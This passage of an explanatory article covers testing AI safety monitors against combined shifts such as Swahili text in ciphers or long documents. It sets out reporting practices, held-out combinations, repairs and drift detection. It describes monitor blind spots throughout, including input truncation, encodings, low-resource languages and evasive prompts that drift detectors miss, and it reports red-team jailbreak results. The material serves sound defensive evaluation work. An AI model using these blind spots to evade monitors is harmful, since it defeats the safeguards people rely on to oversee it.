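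Text can also go missing before it reaches the monitor. The same study's test program kept only the first 1,000 characters of each item, which left only harmless padding in 200 of 300 items in one set of long prompts. A monitor is correct to pass such an item, so these results don't belong in the miss rate. But if the deployed system cuts the monitor's input in the same way, the harmful passage reaches the target model unchecked, which is a real miss. The tester should save the exact text that the monitor received to tell the two cases apart.

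### Three ways to summarise the cells

Here is an invented monitor tested in two languages and three formats. The last two columns use the multiplying rule:

| Cell | Share of harmful requests | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Predicted miss rate | Overestimate of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, plain | 94% | 5% | 0.1% | | |
| English, cipher | 1% | 60% | 4% | | |
| English, long document | 3% | 10% | 0.2% | | |
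| Swahili, plain | 1.5% | 15% | 0.3% | | |
| Swahili, cipher | 0.1% | 62% | 4% | 64.2% | −2.2 points |
| Swahili, long document | 0.4% | 45% | 0.5% | 19.5% | 25.5 points |

Weighting each miss rate by the share of harmful requests it applies to gives an average of 6.1%. This is the right figure for estimating how many harmful requests get through in a month, or for choosing between two versions of a monitor for ordinary use. It suits accidental shifts, such as when someone writes in Swahili because they speak it rather than to evade the monitor.

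Long Swahili documents make up so little of the traffic that even if the monitor missed every harmful one, the average miss rate would rise only to 6.3%. Yet an attacker may be looking for such a weakness, and anyone who found it could use it every time. The traffic shares that weight the average can also change quickly. If a tenth of all harmful requests moved to long Swahili documents, the average would rise to 10% without any change in the monitor.

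The weights are also hard to measure, because operators mostly learn about harmful requests from flags. If reviewers confirm 38 harmful requests among the flags in the Swahili cipher cell, where the monitor catches 38%, about 100 probably arrived. Counting only flagged requests would most underweight the cells where the monitor is weakest. The average false-alarm rate needs separate weights, taken from benign traffic.

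The worst cell is more useful for deciding whether to release a model that could help someone cause serious harm. Here the worst cell is Swahili in cipher, with a 62% miss rate. But the cell with the highest miss rate may not cause the most harm. If the model usefully answers 10% of the missed requests in Swahili cipher and 70% of those in long Swahili documents, the end-to-end failure rates are 6.2% and 31.5%. A release decision should take both rates into account, after a retest of the worst cells on new items, along with false alarms.

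The gap from the reference prediction helps the developer decide what to fix. In Swahili cipher, the monitor does about as badly as predicted from the single-shift tests, and nearly all the errors come from the cipher, so improving the monitor on ciphers should help in both languages. The monitor handles Swahili and long documents fairly well separately, so for long Swahili documents the developer needs to work on the combination. A gap of 25.5 points is also a reason to stop relying on single-shift scores for similar pairs. The gap doesn't show whether the monitor is safe enough, since a cell can match its prediction and still have a 62% miss rate.

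### What to put in the report

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of how researchers evaluate language models and their safety. For each attack, they recorded the target model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts. For each defence, they recorded its robustness and how much it reduced usefulness. When a study omitted these details, they left out its number and kept only a narrower claim. They argue against combining capability, robustness and disclosure into one safety score. They also cite an earlier review of 445 articles about benchmarks, in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

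The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published guidance for developers. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, who might try it, and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control who gets access and those that keep the protection working over time.
3. Gather and document evidence, with outside experts either collecting it or checking it.
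4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and share the reasoning with outside reviewers.

The first step largely determines which cells matter. If the concern is a beginner with a translation website, the test should cover different languages and simple encodings. If the concern is a skilled group with automated tools, the test also needs an adaptive search in addition to the fixed grid.

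Test results alone don't answer the fifth question. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) notes that people often find it hard to connect red-teaming results to real decisions. It proposes a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards keep risk below a stated level. Before running a combined-shift test, the developer should at least write down the miss rate that would delay a release and the cells it applies to.

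In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should publish results both with and without their safeguards, because either alone can mislead. They found that leading companies rarely evaluated their models both ways. In the earlier Bengali results, for example, the whole system looked safe even though its monitor missed most of the harmful requests.

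Putting these recommendations together with the needs of a combined-shift test gives a list like this:

| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| System | Versions of the monitor and target model, what the monitor reads, and its instructions and token limit |
| Threshold | Its value, the benign data behind it, and when the tester fixed it |
| Grid | Factors, levels, the order of the transformations, and the cells nobody ran |
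| Items | Number of seeds, dataset version, checks on the finished items, and how many failed in each cell |
| Results | Misses, false alarms and invalid outputs in every cell, as counts and with intervals |
| End-to-end results | Harmful answers with and without the monitor, and the judge's error rates in each language |
| Prediction | The rule for the reference prediction, named before the test |
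| Attacker | Access, number of attempts, and whether the attacker could adapt |
| Summary | The weights behind any average, and where they came from |
| Retest | The next date, and the changes that would trigger an earlier one |

Most of this is safe to publish, but the exact wording of a successful attack usually isn't, and readers don't need it to understand the grid. UK AISI suggests sharing the full justification with relevant outside parties and possibly publishing a redacted version.

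### Holding out whole combinations

After a poor result, the developer will probably train the monitor on examples from the cells where it failed. A retest with new requests in those cells shows whether the monitor has learned those combinations, but not how it will do on the next combination an attacker tries.

To find out, the tester has to keep some combinations out of the training data completely. Here is one way to divide the twelve combinations of four languages with three encodings:

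| | Symbols for letters | ROT13 | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | **Held out** | Training | Training |
| Hindi | Training | **Held out** | Training |
| Bengali | Training | Training | **Held out** |
| Swahili | **Held out** | Training | Training |

Every language and every encoding still occurs in training, so if the retrained monitor fails on Bengali in Base64, the reason can't be that either one was missing from training. The tester also has to exclude larger combinations that contain a held-out pair, such as a long Bengali document in Base64.

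Suppose the monitor missed 45% of harmful items in both groups before retraining. If it now misses 8% in the training cells and 40% in the held-out cells, it has mostly learned eight particular combinations. If it misses 8% and 12%, the improvement carries over to the held-out cells. If it misses 8% and 3% but flags half of the held-out benign twins, it has probably learned to flag odd-looking text. Image classifiers trained on each corruption alone still did badly on combinations, so the tester should expect some gap between the two groups.

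The held-out cells stay useful only while nobody trains on them or uses them to choose between versions. If a developer tries five versions and keeps the one with the best held-out score, that score overstates how well the version works. It helps to hold out two groups of combinations, one for choosing a version and one for a single final test.

Cunningham and colleagues instead held out people, testing their probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used in training. This prevents one person's favourite tricks from appearing in both sets, which an ordinary random split would allow. But two red-teamers can discover the same combination independently, so it may still appear in both sets. The team also chose the weights for combining two monitors by minimising attack success on the test set itself. Equal weights did almost as well for their best pair, so this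 probably made little difference there.

### Evidence for three repairs

The first two repairs in this table change what the monitor sees, and the last adds a probe to the second:

| Repair | Failures, before and after | Harmless or ordinary requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the input in plain English | 44% and 6% of attacks succeeded | 13% and 17% of disguised benign requests |
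| Judging prompt and response together | 0.0187 and 0.0089 serious jailbreaks per 1,000 red-team queries | 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic |
| Judging them together, with a probe added | 0.0187 and 0.0051 per 1,000 queries | 0.073% and 0.050% of production traffic |

The first repair is a guardrail that Broomfield and colleagues call Structure Rewriting, which rewrites the input in plain English. If the target model refuses the rewritten version, the system returns that refusal. Otherwise, the model answers the original input.

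In principle this suits combined shifts well, because one rewriting can undo the language, the encoding and the splitting at once. The target model's safety training then applies to the kind of text it covers best. The method works only if the rewriting model can decode the input. Broomfield and colleagues recommend using one at least as capable as the target, since a weaker one could fail to decode something that the target can. A harmless request also needs three model calls instead of one.

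The evidence is still narrow because it covers only one target model and two image attacks. The benign set had 90 requests, each disguised in two ways, so the rise from 13% to 17% amounts to about seven items. These results don't show how well rewriting handles a Swahili request in Base64 inside a long document. Finding out would require testing the full grid with the guardrail on and off.

For the second repair, Cunningham and colleagues compared an older system that had separate monitors for prompts and responses with a newer one that had a single monitor for both. Reading each response together with its prompt makes it harder for an attacker to succeed by scattering the request and disguising the answer.

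Red-teamers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the older system and two in 226,000 against the newer one. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The newer system refused less production traffic, so the lower jailbreak rate didn't come from flagging more. It used about 50% more computing.

The rate fell by half, but two jailbreaks are too few to rule out chance. If both systems were equally robust per query, a result at least this favourable to the newer one would occur about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, which the team thinks mattered little. The final system, with the probe, had one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, and a result that good would occur about 15% of the time under the same assumption. The time red-teamers needed also suggests an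 improvement. Four jailbreaks of the older system answered all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each. The newer system had one such jailbreak, which took 100 hours, and the final system had none.

These figures come from people who could combine tricks as they liked, so they give some evidence about combined shifts in general, but they don't show which combinations the repair fixed.

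The third repair, training on more varied data, has less direct support. After training on combined shifts, Shan and colleagues' guard caught over 95% of jailbreak prompts, and Rowe and colleagues' image classifier also improved, but both were tested on combinations like those in training. Neither result includes a false-alarm rate on combinations left out of training. Cunningham and colleagues list automated red-teaming and more representative data as future work. Their probe did no better when trained on more than about a quarter of the available data. More examples of the same kind may therefore add little, and testing on the held-out cells could show whether more varied examples do better.

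### Watching live traffic

Once a monitor is in use, its inputs keep changing and most of them go unlabeled. Operators can still check for drift, which is a difference between recent inputs or scores and earlier ones. A common method compares the scores of, for example, the latest 100 requests with those of a reference set. For each possible score, it calculates the share of each group that falls below that score. It raises an alarm if the largest difference between the two shares is too big.

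Drift tests can detect combined shifts more easily than single ones. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, ran three drift tests on image data. When they altered the images and also removed some of the classes, all three tests detected the change every time on handwritten digits and about 60% of the time on small photographs. Removing classes alone was harder to detect. With only 10% of the images affected, one test detected the combined change from samples of 50 but needed samples of 10,000 to detect added noise. This makes sense because each shift gives the test another difference to find. By analogy, a sudden arrival of long documents in a new language should be easy to detect.

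But the same experiment shows why drift is a poor guide to misses. Adversarial changes, which are designed to fool a classifier while barely altering the image, were the hardest to detect. On the photographs, two of the tests never detected them and the third detected them 7% of the time. Pullu and colleagues conclude that "a drift signal is not a decision rule".

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* found the same problem with a safety monitor. Its drift detector raised a valid alarm in 86.8% of 800 runs in which mostly harmful prompts suddenly replaced ordinary ones, but it raised no alarm in 38 of 40 runs with prompts that had evaded the monitor. Those prompts scored close to zero, as harmless ones do, so there was almost no change in scores to detect. The 40 runs reused only 22 prompts, but the mechanism should apply to any attack that makes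 harmful requests score like harmless ones.

The detector also raised more false alarms on harmless traffic that mixed chat, code, creative writing and conversations, where its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. It can also miss an attacker who sends few requests. In a simulation, shifted prompts had to make up 20% of the traffic for the detector to catch them 80% of the time. Another method, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect them at 4% of traffic, but only after about 930 requests.

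A second monitor can help where drift detection fails. In the same study, Llama Guard flagged 37 of 49 attacks that had fooled the first classifier, so a disagreement between the two is a good reason to have a person review the input. An attacker with full access to both monitors can still evade both. In a separate experiment with two closely related classifiers, such an attacker got both scores below the threshold on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had first rated unsafe.

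To measure errors, someone has to label some of the traffic. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels needed by letting a model label most of the data and using a small human-labelled sample to correct its bias. In its simplest form,

estimated error = error on unlabelled data by the model's labels + (error by human labels − error by the model's labels, both on the labelled sample).

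Suppose the model's labels give a 3% error rate on 10,000 requests. On 200 requests that people have also labelled, the model's labels give 4% and the human labels give 6%. The estimate is then 3% + (6% − 4%) = 5%. The method raises an alarm only when the lower confidence limit on the average error since deployment exceeds the upper limit on the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a level set in advance, even if the model's labels are inaccurate.

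An overall error rate can hide a safety monitor's failures. If it is a running average, months of good results can mask a new problem. It can also reveal little about misses, because harmful requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 will usually contain none, so the estimated error will consist almost entirely of false alarms. Misses are easier to find when more requests are labelled from unusual cells and from cases where two monitors disagree, but the analysis then has to correct for this oversampling.

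The most direct check is to keep running items with known labels, including some from every important combined cell, through a copy of the live system. The operator can do this on a schedule and after every update to the monitor or the target model. In Shire and Kim's experiment, updating the underlying model alone raised a probe's false-alarm rate about fifteenfold. If drift detection shows users have started combining shifts in a way the grid doesn't include, the tester should add a cell for that combination and write new items for it.
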